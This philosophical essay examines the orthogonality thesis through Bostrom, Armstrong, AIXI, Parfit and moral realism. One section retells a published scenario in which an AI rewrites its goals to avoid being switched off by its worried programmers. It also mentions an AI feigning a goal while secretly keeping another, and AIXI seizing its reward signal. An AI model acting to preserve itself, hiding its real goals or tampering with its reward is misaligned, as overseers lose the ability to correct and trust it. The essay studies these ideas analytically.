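Bostrom's most exotic suggestion is a highly intelligent system so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to a belief or a desire. If it has no beliefs, no belief can motivate it. Bostrom says the thesis would be true if someone could build such a system to pursue "any given final goal".

Danaher objects that this is "little more than a restatement of the orthogonality thesis", and he is right. A rationalist might grant that a mind without beliefs is possible and still ask why its designers could give it any goal they liked. Bostrom's only answer is that the thesis holds if they could. As an argument, this would be circular in the same way as Whately's example about freedom of speech. If Bostrom was only describing a way in which the thesis might be true, the description gives no reason to believe it.

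The system is also hard to describe. To predict events, it would need internal states that change with the world, and to steer towards an outcome, it would need something that favours that outcome. These are at least rough counterparts of beliefs and desires. *Superintelligence 9* quotes a passage in which Danaher admits that he has trouble imagining an AI without such counterparts, partly because it is unclear what would count as one. Even if our standard is too strict for the machine's states to count as beliefs, a moral realist can still ask whether those states might register moral facts and affect what the machine does. The thesis loses very little if Bostrom drops this suggestion, because the other three don't rely on it.

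### Why "intelligence" and not "rationality"

Bostrom's last suggestion concedes the most to his opponents. He grants, for the sake of argument, that there are objective moral facts, that every fully rational agent would grasp them, and that nobody could fully grasp them without wanting to act on them. The thesis could still be true, he argues, if an agent could be flawless at instrumental reasoning while lacking some other faculty that is either part of full rationality or needed to fully grasp moral facts.

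This is why Bostrom states the thesis in terms of intelligence rather than rationality. He says some philosophers use "rationality" for a "normatively thicker" concept. If being rational includes responding to every good reason, we can't know whether a rational agent could devote itself to paperclips until we know whether there is a good reason not to. Philosophers may never agree about that, and engineers who want to predict what a machine will do can't wait for an agreed answer.

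A rationalist can accept the choice of word without changing their view, because they can still call the machine irrational. They can also accept that an agent might have one faculty without the other, if they think reason is a set of separable abilities. Rationalists who think instrumental reason can't exist on its own will reject this premise. For them, the thesis may hold for simple planners but not for anything that reasons flawlessly about means.

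### The man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays

Bostrom's example of someone who may be irrational without being unintelligent is the man in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) who doesn't care about future Tuesdays. In Parfit's account, the man minds what is happening to him on a Tuesday as much as anyone would, but he never minds in advance. He would therefore choose a painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he is the one it will hurt, and that Tuesday is just a name in a conventional calendar. Parfit calls his indifference a "bare fact" about him.

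Parfit judges this pattern of concern irrational because the agony's coming on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it, and it is irrational to prefer the worse of two pains for no reason. By "irrational" he means only "open to rational criticism", and he exempts simple likes and dislikes, such as loving cold showers or hating the squeak of chalk. He criticizes preferences that draw an arbitrary line between equally bad pains. He finds the same fault in a man who gives generously to flood victims within a mile of his home but won't help those a quarter of a mile further away. A blog post, *Examples of Irrational Desires* (2007), describes the fault as a failure to treat like cases alike.

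Parfit is arguing against followers of Hume who think a desire is open to rational criticism only if it involves a mistaken belief. To refute them, he needs an example of a man who has an irrational preference but no false beliefs, and Bostrom needs almost the same example. Danaher takes Parfit to hold that a practically rational agent could not sustain the indifference, but Parfit is more cautious in *Reasons and Persons*. He considers the reply that people who know the facts and think clearly would never have such desires. He says this reply is trivial if "thinking clearly" is defined to exclude them. If it is instead a factual claim, he says its truth is "hard to predict", and a theory of rationality should still identify which desires are irrational. Parfit's view that the man is irrational is therefore compatible with Bostrom's view that he might be an excellent planner.

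It isn't clear whether a paperclip maximiser would be irrational by Parfit's standard. He thinks it irrational to want something that is in no respect worth wanting. But he discusses the philosopher Thomas Nagel's example of someone who wants there to be parsley on the moon simply because they like the idea, and calls this "an excellent whim". He also says that having no concern for other people is deplorable but may not be irrational.

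The philosopher Sharon Street denies that the Tuesday man has to be irrational. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post that disagrees with her, reports that she distinguishes two versions of him. In one, his preferences change at midnight. His earlier self schemes to have the operation on Tuesday, and his Tuesday self tries to get out of it, almost as if a different agent had taken over his body for the day. In the other, he is indifferent to Tuesday's pain even while he feels it. Street imagines an agent called Indy, whose psychology changes in a regular cycle, perhaps because of a bizarre evolutionary history. On Tuesdays Indy is detached from his pain, like a Buddhist monk who stays calm while hot coals burn him. When we picture Indy in this much detail, he no longer seems so irrational.

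The blogger replies that Indy has an ordinary preference to have his pain when it won't make him suffer. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped caring about pain. A truly Tuesday-indifferent man would have the same experiences every day and discount some of them only because of the date. The blogger proposes a test in which Indy must choose between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday, caused by a machine that also convinces him it is Wednesday. Choosing Wednesday would show that he does care about suffering on Tuesdays, while choosing Tuesday would make him as irrational as Parfit's man.

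Bostrom doesn't need to take a side. Street and the blogger disagree about whether the man's preference makes sense, but neither suggests that he is bad at satisfying it. Someone who chose Tuesday in the blogger's test would have made no planning error. The wider debate about such preferences also remains open. Podgorski (2025) notes in *Rationality and Time Bias* that common sense treats some ways of caring about time as rational and others as irrational, but that these judgments are "surprisingly challenging" to justify.

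Planning does become a problem if the man's preferences change at midnight. Suppose he pays a fee on Monday to book the operation for Tuesday, then pays another on Tuesday morning to postpone it until Wednesday. He could have saved both fees by booking Wednesday from the start. A clever planner would foresee this and arrange on Monday that he couldn't cancel. That would serve his Monday preferences well, but over the years he would waste a great deal of effort working against his own later preferences. Bostrom's point is easier to defend if the man gives Tuesday's pain no weight on any day, including Tuesday, because then his plans never conflict.

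### How much would self-motivating moral truths rule out?

Another forum critic admits that Bostrom's claim about missing faculties is hard to dispute, because Bostrom says only what would follow *if* an agent could lack them. The critic asks how many combinations of intelligence and goals would remain if moral truths motivated everyone who understood them.

The critic begins with the Tuesday man, who doesn't mind pain on Tuesdays. He wants to avoid suffering on other days, and he may be very good at that. The critic argues that he would plan very badly if he wanted to suffer as little as possible over his whole life, because he would accept agony on Tuesdays to spare himself on other days. Whether an irrational attitude makes someone unintelligent would then depend on their goal. But the man doesn't have that lifetime goal. The critic's point would apply to someone who couldn't think about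 pain on Tuesdays, and who would therefore make a poor anaesthetist.

In the critic's main argument, a machine that set out to turn everyone into paperclips would meet resistance, so it would have to predict what humans would do. The critic supposes that human behaviour depends on moral truths, so the machine could predict it accurately only by understanding those truths. Understanding them would motivate the machine to act on them, and it would change its plans to avoid harming anyone. If this is right, self-motivating moral truths rule out a superintelligence with a goal that harms humans, which is the combination that people who worry about AI fear most.

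The critic allows for exceptions. The harm might be too small for anyone to notice, people might discover it too late, or the machine might be so powerful that nothing they did would matter. Implicit knowledge of moral truths might also not be enough to motivate action. The exception for very powerful machines makes the argument less reassuring, because morality would restrain only a machine that still had to outwit us.

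The weakest step is from prediction to moral understanding. To predict what people will do, a machine has to know what they believe about right and wrong, but not which of those beliefs are true, just as an atheist can predict who will be in church on Sunday. The critic could answer that people hold some moral beliefs because those beliefs are true, so a full explanation of human behaviour must mention moral facts. Even so, the machine might know the explanation without the kind of understanding that motivates. A rationalist who thinks that nobody could predict people well without that kind of understanding should reject Bostrom's premise about missing faculties. The thesis would then be safe only for agents that don't need to understand people, such as one that counts grains of sand on an empty planet.

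Bostrom's own exceptions concern other things, such as limited memory and the desire to be stupid. *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014), another blog post, points out that he called them "weak constraints" in the 2012 paper but dropped the word "weak" in *Superintelligence*. The blogger argues that they rule out indefinitely many combinations and so, strictly speaking, defeat the thesis. But the number of excluded combinations matters less than which ones they are. Self-motivating moral truths might exclude a superintelligent paperclip maximiser, whereas limits on memory don't.

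### Should Bostrom simply rely on Hume?

One member of the reading group in *Superintelligence 9* has the opposite complaint, that the Humean theory of motivation is correct and Bostrom is "splitting hairs" by keeping his distance from it. The commenter argues that we can measure a motive's strength only against other motives. So if an agent's desires could overwhelm its motivating beliefs, those beliefs motivate only weakly, and Hume was close enough to the truth. Similarly, if the thoughts an agent uses to predict events are separate from those that move it to act, that is more or less what Hume's theory claims.

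The commenter overlooks that the Humean theory is about every agent, whereas Bostrom claims only that certain agents are possible. His point about overriding desires requires only that, at any level of intelligence, there could be an agent whose desire is stronger than its moral beliefs, even if moral beliefs outweigh desires in every other agent. His point about missing beliefs requires only one possible agent that predicts superbly and has no beliefs that motivate by themselves. Someone could accept both points and still think that Hume was wrong about human beings.

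If Bostrom did rely on Hume, his argument would not be circular, because philosophers have defended the Humean theory on grounds that don't assume orthogonality. But the argument would persuade only people who accept the theory. Danaher is inclined to accept a version of the motivating-belief objection. Because he is unsure of it and superintelligence could be dangerous, he recommends that we proceed for now "as if" the orthogonality thesis is true, which may be sensible caution but isn't evidence for the thesis.

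Hume's theory would also prove less than the commenter seems to think, because it doesn't imply that whatever makes an agent more intelligent will leave its desires unchanged. The theory allows that the treatment that turns a drug user into a genius might also weaken the craving directly, without giving the person any new belief about drugs.

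## Arguing for independence from designs that could exist

Defenders can also try to show that great skill and a strange goal could coexist by describing an agent that has both. If someone describes a machine that plans superbly and whose only goal is to make paperclips, and nothing in the description is impossible, then such a machine could exist, whatever the truth about human motivation. Armstrong argues this way in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He avoids the dispute over objective moral truths because he thinks the main question is empirical and concerns which motivations someone could actually code into an AI.

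### Armstrong's restricted thesis

Armstrong concedes that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally, and he makes much the same exceptions as Bostrom. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, even indirectly, as when an agent wants to impress people who would like it to be less efficient. He also excludes goals so complicated that they would cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down. With these exceptions, he claims that "high-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals".

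The reasons for these exclusions have nothing to do with whether intelligence improves goals, so the exclusions don't make the thesis empty in the way Geraschenko feared. Armstrong even allows impossible goals, such as disproving *modus ponens*, the rule that lets us infer Q from P and "if P then Q". An agent with this goal would soon realise that it had to prove classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally attempted. Yudkowsky excludes self-contradictory goals because his version of the thesis concerns how well an agent could achieve its goal, whereas Armstrong asks only whether an agent could have it.

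The restricted thesis is that, for almost any goal, some highly intelligent agent could have it. It doesn't include the claim that an agent could keep its goal while becoming more intelligent. Armstrong uses "intelligent" to mean effective at achieving goals in a wide range of situations. He attributes goals based only on an agent's behavior, regardless of what causes it. An agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions, so a machine that ends up making ice cream whatever happens has ice cream among its goals.

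### From an ideal agent to a feasible one

Armstrong begins with AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined mathematically. AIXI receives observations and numerical rewards from its environment. It considers every environment that a computer could simulate, gives more weight to simpler ones, and updates the weights as observations come in. It then takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer of any size could run AIXI exactly. But someone can turn any measurable goal into a reward signal, and AIXI would then pursue that goal about as well as any agent could.

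An impossible agent doesn't show that a possible one exists, so Armstrong adds a thought experiment. He imagines giving an AIXI-like super-agent some goal G and asking it to design an AI that could exist in our world and would achieve G as well as possible. If the super-agent would succeed, then such a design exists, even though the super-agent itself is impossible, just as a proof can exist even if no real mathematician would have the patience to find it.

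Armstrong then lists what someone must accept in order to deny the thesis for a goal G:

1. No efficient real-world algorithm with goal G can exist.
2. A designer with goal G and unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail to produce one.
3. A human society that badly wanted to design one would fail, even with a million years, huge resources and great knowledge of AI.
4. A human society with ample resources that badly wanted to achieve G could not do so. (Here the society itself counts as the algorithm.)
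5. No alien society could do so either.
6. No pattern of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, could produce a highly efficient intelligence that pursues G.
7. No evolutionary or environmental pressure could produce one.

He calls these "extraordinarily strong claims", and says that the later ones follow from the first and illustrate how strong it is.

Most of them do follow, because nobody can design, train or breed something that can't exist. But this also limits what the list can prove. Physicists believe that a million years and unlimited money would not produce a perpetual motion machine, and they don't find this extraordinary, because they have an argument that such machines are impossible. Someone with an argument that clear thinkers can't care only about paperclips will accept most of the list without finding it extraordinary either.

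Claim 4 is different because we have independent evidence against it. People can pursue almost anything if the incentive is strong enough, and Armstrong says claim 4 contradicts everything we know about human nature. However, claim 4 follows from claim 1 only if a society that pursues G for money, or under threat, counts as an agent with G as its final goal. A critic can agree that the society would succeed but deny that G is its final goal.

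The thought experiment about the super-agent has a gap too. The best feasible AI with goal G might not be very good, just as the best umbrella a brilliant engineer could make out of sugar would still dissolve in the rain. If the super-agent were also free to choose the AI's goal, it might decide that the best way to get paperclips was to build an AI that wanted something else and pay it. To exclude these possibilities, Armstrong would need a reason to think that a feasible agent with goal G could be highly intelligent, which is the conclusion he is arguing for.

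The AI researcher Paul Christiano makes a similar point in the comments on Yudkowsky's entry. He thinks the only robust argument for the thesis is that agents with unlimited computing power can probably have any goal, and that we can't infer anything about efficiency from this. Perhaps directing a large system towards a complicated goal takes more work at every level than a simple goal would. Human values would then be a more likely exception to the thesis than the goal of making paperclips. Christiano would still call the thesis "very likely" if an agent with an arbitrary goal needed to be only half as efficient as its rivals, but he thinks 99 per cent confidence is far too high.

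Yudkowsky replies in the entry that there is no known reason why agents that maximise worthwhile happiness should have efficient versions and paperclip maximisers should not. He adds that researchers have been finding less wasteful designs, none of which restricts the choice of goal. As of early 2017, though, the most advanced of these designs needed computing time that grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the statements they reasoned about, so they were still far from practical to run.

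### What AIXI is best at

To say that AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible, we need a measure of intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reviewed psychologists' definitions and concluded that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turned this into a formula:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) · *V*(*π*, *μ*), where the sum runs over every environment *μ* in the set *E*.

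The symbols mean the following:

- *π* is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far.
- *μ* is an environment, which determines how likely each observation and reward is, given everything that has happened so far.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
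- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a "reference machine", an idealised computer that can run any program.
- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with an 11-bit description has a weight of 1/2,048.
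- Υ(*π*), the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score because it does well in one fairly complicated environment and badly everywhere else. AIXI gets the highest possible score.

The formula does not include the agent's own final goal. Legg and Hutter considered building a goal into each agent, but decided against it because each agent would then have only one goal. Instead, the environment gives out rewards, and every agent's task is to collect them. An agent learns to play chess in an environment that rewards winning at chess, and to solve puzzles in one that rewards solving them.

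A paperclip maximiser fits this scheme badly. In an environment that rewards winning at chess, it might ignore the board and look for wire. It would then get a low score even if it planned very well, unless it worked out that earning rewards would lead to more paperclips. Scoring each agent on how well it achieves its own goal could correct this, but an agent that wanted only for the sun to rise would then get a perfect score for doing nothing.

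AIXI has a similar limitation, because its only final goal is reward. If its programmers reward it for making paperclips, it makes them to get the reward, and it would have no further use for them if it could seize control of the reward signal. Yudkowsky notes that AIXI-tl, a version that a computer could in principle run, can care only about its sensory inputs, and that it would be hard to adapt it to want huge diamonds in the outside world. AIXI therefore shows that an agent can be highly skilled at many tasks while pursuing only reward, which is enough to refute the claim that every powerful mind must end up wanting what is good. To show that almost any final goal is possible, a defender of the thesis needs examples of agents that care about the world itself.

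The claim that AIXI is supremely intelligent also has a problem, because the complexity of an environment depends on the reference machine. A program that is short on one machine may be long on another. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the machine can change how agents rank, but expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference machine is simple.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much the choice of reference machine can change an agent's score. One of their proofs takes AIXI's first action and constructs an environment in which that action leads to "hell", where the reward is always 0, and every other first action leads to "heaven", where the reward is always 1. Some reference machine gives this environment 99 per cent of the total weight. Under that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and any agent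 that opens with a different action scores at least 0.99. They also show that some machine makes "do nothing" almost the most intelligent policy. They conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

Leike and Hutter regard the machines in their proofs as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that if we required the reference machine to be simple by the standards of another machine, we would then have to choose that other machine. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) questions the weights more generally. It supports linking intelligence to good decisions, but rejects Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, as a reason for giving simpler environments more weight.

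In this framework the environment also determines what earns reward, so choosing the weights means choosing which tasks count most. "Any level of intelligence" therefore doesn't refer to a single, task-neutral scale. Armstrong can argue without such a scale. He calls an AI superhuman if it beats the best human at almost every task, such as research, writing novels and running companies. He also replaces AIXI with a vast supercomputer outside the universe that understands physics, predicts the future and advises an obedient agent inside. Because this adviser already knows our world, it doesn't need weights for every possible environment.

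### One planner, two goals

An agent that cares about the world can use the decision rule from Tarsney's model, which multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the results. Suppose a planner runs a town's paperclip factory and its hospital for a year and can choose among three plans.

| Plan | Predicted outcome | Expected paperclips | Expected patients treated |
|---|---|---|---|
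| Turn the hospital into a factory | 10 million paperclips and no patients | 10 million | 0 |
| Build a power station to supply both | 80% chance it works: 14 million paperclips and 5,000 patients; 20% chance it fails: 1 million paperclips and 1,000 patients | 11.4 million | 4,200 |
| Turn the factory into a hospital | No paperclips and 6,000 patients | 0 | 6,000 |

The planner will build the power station if its utility function counts paperclips, and close the factory if the function counts patients. It makes the same predictions in both cases, and only the last step differs. A town resident who saw the paperclip planner keep the hospital open might easily think that it cared about the patients.

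Suppose the planner then gets better at engineering and realises that the power station has only a 50 per cent chance of working. The second plan now offers 7.5 million paperclips and 3,000 patients. A planner that counts paperclips will switch to the first plan and close the hospital, while one that counts patients will still close the factory. Better knowledge has changed one planner's choice without changing either planner's goal.

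The example assumes that prediction and goal are separate parts of the planner. The planner can fill in the table without consulting its utility function, which stays the same as the table improves. Armstrong admits that the thesis would be "trivially true" for an AI built like this, since its designers could replace one utility function with another. In an earlier draft, he treats any goal, at a high level of abstraction, as equivalent to maximising a utility function. In the published paper, he notes that many designs, including neural networks, genetic algorithms and human beings, have no separate utility function, and he tries to defend the thesis without relying on one.

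The trivial case isn't circular as an argument that some such agent could exist. If a machine is built with a separate, replaceable goal, it is trivially true that the goal can be changed. Defenders of the thesis still need to show that such a machine could be highly intelligent on a realistic amount of computing power. A planner with three options can examine them all, but one with more options than there are atoms in the universe has to choose which to think about, and its goal will influence that choice. Yudkowsky accepts that an efficient agent must choose which experiments to run and which questions to spend time on. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* goes further and denies that intelligence and values are separate in anything that evolved.

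Armstrong also gives a more concrete argument that intelligence and goals are separate. An Oracle, in his sense, is a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, including what would happen if someone took a given action. If people could build one, they could connect it to an AI of human ability that wanted paperclips. This AI would ask what each of its options would lead to and pick the one that produced the most paperclips. The combined system would be superintelligent and would pursue paperclips. So anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis for superintelligence must deny that Oracles are possible.

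This is a fair argument against a rationalist who already believes that an honest question-answering machine could exist, because the answers are no harder to find when the person asking has bad motives. A rationalist could reply that an Oracle would understand morality, be moved by it, and refuse to help. But a machine that refused would not be an Oracle in Armstrong's sense, and the rationalist would have to explain why nobody could build one that simply answered. The rationalist could instead reply that the combination isn't a single mind, and that the paperclip lover is like a foolish king with a wise adviser. That would protect the claim that no superintelligent *mind* wants only paperclips, but it wouldn't reassure anyone worried about what the combination would do.

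### From a hired goal to a final goal

Humans have a great variety of goals, though they have no utility function that could simply be replaced. Armstrong lists saints, serial killers, firefighters and conceptual artists, and argues that if people could build AI at all, they could probably give it any goal that some human has had, for instance by making a digital copy of that person's brain. To extend the argument beyond human goals, he imagines taking a charity worker obsessed with saving the lives of people they never meet, and replacing "saving lives" with "maximising the number of paperclips". He calls this more speculative, and it assumes that the goal could be replaced without damaging the worker's abilities.

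Armstrong's argument is stronger for goals that people pursue as means. A gun to the head can make someone do almost anything without changing how intelligent they are, and employees will spend years on tasks they would never choose. Armstrong proposes building the same kind of coercion into a machine. A simple routine would measure progress towards G, and would punish or erase the intelligent part of the machine if progress was too slow.

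This machine has goal G by Armstrong's behavioural test, because it steers towards G from many starting points. But the clever part pursues G only to survive. A rationalist who thinks that no clear thinker could want paperclips for their own sake can therefore agree that the machine is possible, and using it against them would mean using "final goal" in two different senses. Armstrong adds that if the clever part was anything like a human, it would soon adopt G as its own, as hostages sometimes come to sympathise with their captors. But that is a prediction about human psychology, and hostages who come to sympathise with their captors may not be thinking clearly.

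Yudkowsky's alien, who pays a fortune for every paperclip, makes the same move without the violence. We can set out the argument as follows:

1. If the alien paid us, we could work out how to make enormous numbers of paperclips.
2. To do so, we would have to work out which policies lead to the most paperclips, and the answer doesn't depend on why we want to know.
3. So an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could work it out at least as well.

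A rationalist has no reason to reject the first two steps. That makes this argument better than the one from the definition of intelligence, which begins with a claim that only believers in orthogonality accept. The difficulty is getting to step 3. In the comments on Yudkowsky's entry, Geraschenko says the argument seems to be about how hard it is to accomplish different goals, not how hard it is to hold them, though he admits that he doesn't fully understand it. For example, a good actor can be paid to play a man who believes he is made of glass, and can do it brilliantly, but it doesn't follow that a man who really believed this could act equally well.

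Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* helps to fill the gap. This entry on Yudkowsky's reference site answers a different objection, that agents that love resources for their own sake would always be better at collecting them than agents that want resources in order to make paperclips. A paperclip maximiser that explores space has a long chain of subgoals. It moves a lever to lay some rails, lays the rails to transport titanium, and needs the titanium for a probe that will find more matter to turn into paperclips. At every step, it must avoid anything that would interfere with the goals further up the chain. Any competent agent has to do this all the time, so changing the final goal should make little difference to the effort of planning. Even if planning took 5 per cent more effort, the agent would do better to accept that than to build more efficient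 helpers that kept the resources for themselves.

We can apply this to someone who works for the alien. She moves levers to run a factory, runs the factory to make paperclips, makes paperclips to earn money, and wants the money for her children. If we remove the money and the children, the goals that remain are those of a paperclip maximiser, and pursuing them takes almost all of the difficult thinking. This is a good reason to believe that an agent whose final goal is paperclips could plan as well as she does.

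The alien example is a weaker reason to believe that making paperclips could remain an agent's final goal. The worker has a further reason to make paperclips, but the maximiser has none. A rationalist may think that a good reasoner who looked for such a reason and found none would lose interest. A defender can reply that the worker's reasons also run out eventually, perhaps with her love for her children, which needs no further reason. The rationalist will answer that children are worth caring about and paperclips aren't. The example can't settle this, since everyone who works for the alien has some other reason to make paperclips.

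Yudkowsky recognises this problem. He denies that a paperclip maximiser would need a blind spot, and he says that any special difficulty in *continuing* to want paperclips would count against the thesis. The argument therefore doesn't beg the question against rationalists, but it still needs a separate argument that a paperclip maximiser could reflect on its goal and keep it. Armstrong's claim about the highly motivated society needs the same support.

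### Keeping a goal while becoming more intelligent

The restricted thesis is about agents that could exist, and some process would have to produce a real superintelligence. It might improve itself in stages, or a group of less capable AIs might design it. Armstrong thinks the thesis is most vulnerable here, because the process might not be able to produce every goal. He distinguishes two ways this could happen. According to "incompleteness", there are large categories of goals that no superintelligence of human design could have. According to "convergence", every such superintelligence would end up with one of a small set of goals.

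Armstrong argues against convergence by pointing out that designers want their machine to share their goal. If their goal was immoral and they suspected that clever machines drift towards morality, they would do everything they could to prevent the drift. Convergence requires that they fail even when they know what to expect. Armstrong finds this very unlikely, though he admits that the argument is weaker against incompleteness. The argument works well if the drift is a kind of malfunction, but some rationalists think of it as a discovery, more like finding a mistake in a proof. Designers who wanted a superb mathematician would find it hard to stop the machine from noticing one particular mistake.

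In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström describe agents that give up their goals for a different reason. The three accept that an agent will usually want to keep its final goal, because it judges any change by the goal it already has, but they think there are exceptions when other agents are watching.

In their main story, a paperclip maximiser reaches roughly human intelligence, and its programmers begin to worry that it might one day turn them into paperclips. They ask what it can do to calm their fears. It considers promising to look after them, but realises that it would have no reason to keep the promise once they could no longer switch it off, and that they probably know this. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want. To use invented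 numbers, suppose that with its old goal it would make 1,000 paperclips if it survived, but has only a 10 per cent chance of surviving, so it can expect to make 100. With the new goal it would make only 400, but has a 90 per cent chance of surviving, so it can expect to make 360. Changing its goal is therefore the better choice even by the standard of the old goal. Much later, when the machine is powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to.

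A machine can't always get by with pretending to have the new goal while secretly keeping the old one. Miller and colleagues give the example of a villain who holds a gun to your head and has a scanner that can read your utility function. If you don't change what you want, he will shoot you and destroy everything you value. The scanner would detect pretending, so your best plan includes really changing. Such cases usually require that the agent cares how others treat it and that others can at least partly see what it wants.

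These cases are counterexamples to strong orthogonality, the version of the thesis that covers every environment. A more intelligent machine will usually understand strategy better, so its intelligence affects how it rewrites its goal. The weak version requires only that some suitable environment exist, and it still holds because a machine much more powerful than everyone around it doesn't need to win anyone's trust. The preprint's title, *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, didn't include the word "Strong".

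Armstrong's restricted thesis also survives, since the machine in the story had its original goal for a while. The story instead weakens the further assumption that an intelligent agent will keep whatever goal it starts with. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, accepted by *Philosophical Studies*, challenges that assumption more directly by arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals. If that is right, an agent could give up the goal of making paperclips without making any mistake about means and ends, even when the change would lead to fewer paperclips.

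Miller and colleagues also describe an extreme environment in which many machines with the same technology compete for scarce resources. Any machine that falls slightly behind dies, and the machines can't agree to compete less. Each gains an advantage by giving up a little more of its original goal to become a better ally or a more frightening enemy. The survivors may all end up with nearly the same utility function. They would have converged on these goals without any moral discovery, because the goals helped them survive.

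## Whether knowing the moral truth would change an agent's goals

Blackmail and competition might make a machine give up its goal, but many critics of the orthogonality thesis expect a better reason. They think that a superintelligence would find out what is really worth doing and would then want to do it. Their argument has three premises:

1. Moral realism: some moral claims are true, whatever anyone thinks or wants.
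2. Knowability: any sufficiently intelligent agent would come to know these truths.
3. Moral internalism: anyone who sincerely judges that an act is right has some motivation to do it.

If all three are true, every sufficiently intelligent agent has some motive to act morally, so a superintelligence that cares only about paperclips is impossible. Danaher's motivating-belief objection is a shorter version of this argument.

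Häggström defends the thesis, but in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* he takes these conditions seriously and calls their combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts that they all hold. If they did, he writes, the world would be beautifully benign, because its laws would guarantee that any sufficiently intelligent arrangement of matter would strive for the good. He had already listed moral realism among four possible weak points of his own side's theory in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019).

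The third premise starts from the observation, made in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), that people's moral judgements typically motivate them to some degree, even though they don't always do what they think they ought to. Internalists think this connection is necessary. Häggström's version of the premise is stronger, because he supposes that knowing the moral truth would compel an agent to act on it. *Motivational Internalism and Folk Intuitions* defines internalism as requiring only that someone who judges an act wrong is "at least to some extent" motivated not to do it. This weaker claim is easier to defend, and it still rules out a machine that wants only paperclips, though not one whose desire for paperclips overrides its moral motive.

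Even if the argument succeeds, a moral superintelligence could be bad for humans. Häggström cites an example from Bostrom in which the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, so only total pleasure minus total suffering matters. A superintelligence that acted on this would have strong reason to turn all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram and second. Human brains are far from that arrangement, so we would all die. Bostrom suggests a compromise that would turn almost the whole accessible universe into hedonium but keep the Milky Way for us.

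Even if the argument fails, a weaker one could succeed. Following a suggestion of Armstrong's, Häggström pictures an agent's goal as a point that moves through a space of possible goals as the agent reflects. The point can come to rest almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, but only at the goal that morality prescribes if the Tall Order holds. There might instead be a few hundred resting places, in which case reflection would rule out most goals without leading every agent to the same one.

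### Would a superintelligence find the moral truth?

Realists often compare morality with mathematics to argue that moral truths can be known. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) points out that a human, an AI and an extraterrestrial who all prove a theorem correctly will reach the same result. If moral truths are real in the same way, there is "a decent chance" that humans and AIs will agree about them. Sekatskaya claims only a decent chance because how anyone discovers moral truths remains an open question.

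A critic of the thesis, writing on a forum in 2023, is more confident. The critic argues that a machine would have to know calculus and understand why no bachelor can be married in order to take over the world. These facts aren't learned by observation, and a mind that can work them out should be able to work out moral facts too. The critic thinks that expecting a machine to reason superbly about everything except morality is like expecting it to reason superbly about everything except black holes. On this view, being able to imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser doesn't support the thesis, because we can also imagine a brilliant mind that rejects evolution, and nobody expects a superintelligence to do so even though a few clever creationists exist.

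The comparison with creationism supports a claim about what is likely. As one reader replied, a superintelligent creationist doesn't seem impossible, and Bostrom's official thesis is only about what is possible. To refute it, the critic would have to show that every sufficiently intelligent agent finds the moral truth.

The comparison with mathematics also has a weakness, because a mistake in arithmetic sooner or later leads to a contradiction, while "only paperclips matter" doesn't seem to contradict anything. Another reader of the critic's essay, who is sympathetic to moral realism, compares the space of possible beliefs to a huge spider's web with many dense clusters, each a set of beliefs that fit together perfectly. On this view, reasoning moves a thinker along a thread towards the nearest cluster, whether or not it is the true one. A thinker who starts in the wrong part of the web will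 become more consistent but never arrive at the truth. The critic answers that, besides removing inconsistencies, reasoning lets us grasp new truths, such as that a pain matters just as much on a Tuesday. Neither explains how such insight would work in a machine. Still, a realist can reject the knowability premise without being a sceptic about human moral knowledge, since humans may have started in a good part of the web.

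Dung cites some historical evidence from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson for a link between intelligence and moral insight. Very few great twentieth-century scientists supported the Nazis, although Werner Heisenberg is an exception. This is weak evidence about machines. Einstein and many other physicists who left Germany were Jewish and didn't need unusual insight to see what was wrong with Nazism. Those who weren't Jewish presumably already cared about other people to some extent, so their intelligence may only have helped them see what that concern required.

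A paperclip maximiser may also have little reason to look for moral truths. One commenter on *How many philosophers accept the orthogonality thesis?*, a forum post about survey data, suggests that almost any AI would find some things useful to discover, but that morality isn't one of them. Another commenter replies that someone could tell the machine what is moral. The machine could then state the moral truths, but it might still lack the kind of knowledge that motivates.

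### How many philosophers accept the premises?

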